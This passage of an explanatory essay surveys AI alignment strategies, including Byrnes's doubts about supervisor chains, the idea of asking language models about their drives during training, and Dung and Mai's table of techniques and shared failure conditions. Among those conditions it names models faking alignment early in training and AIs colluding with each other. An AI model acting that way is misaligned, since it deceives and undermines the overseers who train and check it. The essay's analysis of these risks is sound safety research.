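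Byrnes trusts current language models well enough, but wrote in 2025 that they weren't competent enough to make a huge difference. That judgment may be out of date. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind this figure, and it is weak evidence of whether Claude could align a different kind of AI.

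Byrnes also has doubts about supervisors of the new kind. He doesn't know how to make even a weak one trustworthy, so the chain would have nothing to start from. Even a trustworthy one might change along with the agent it checks, and its spot checks might save little work. He also expects that language models able to do all this research would invent the more dangerous agents themselves, unless they were wiser and better at cooperating than people.

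A language model might also help with its own training. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* argues that these models learn language and human values well before they are capable enough to take over, so developers could ask one during training whether it is acquiring bad drives. They couldn't do this with an agent that learned to act before it learned to speak. No experiment supports the proposal, and a model might be unable to report its drives accurately. A reader of the post adds that older, hand-written kinds of AI would be easier to analyse than any neural network, so a change of paradigm could also have advantages.

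### Techniques that fail together

Developers who doubt any single technique usually combine several. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that this helps only if the techniques fail for different reasons. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion (0.1¹⁰) if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail at the same time.

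Dung and Mai judged seven techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail:

- The technique costs too much for developers to adopt.
- AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- Models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
- AIs collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly.
- Judging an answer is no easier than producing it.
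- Models draw dangerous lessons from their safety training.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference fine-tuning | People rate outputs | 5 |
| Constitutional training | An AI rates outputs by written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
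| Representation engineering | Researchers read and edit concepts in activations | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but has no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | People split tasks among weaker AIs, then train on the results | 2 |

The first three techniques share five weaknesses. Dung and Mai attribute this to the fact that all three depend on pretraining followed by fine-tuning and assume that judging is easier than doing. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since the only condition that clearly defeats both is dangerous generalisation from safety training. But these are judgments rather than measurements, and they aren't always consistent. For example, Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as free of deception and collusion in their table, but write in the text that its AIs may be prone to both.

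The list omits a change in the kind of AI, which could make many techniques fail at once. If there is a 5% chance that a new design defeats all ten techniques in the example, the total risk is at least 5%, and adding an eleventh technique that depends on the current design can't bring it below that. A new design might also remove some dangers. Researchers have linked the broad misbehaviour in the fifth condition to "evil" characters that models learn in pretraining, and Dung and Mai see no particular reason to expect this misbehaviour in systems trained very differently.

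They also suggest keeping some methods in reserve for when conditions change. If Alexander is right about how quickly laboratories could scale up a new design, researchers would need to test those methods now on small planners and continually learning agents, while these systems are still weak.
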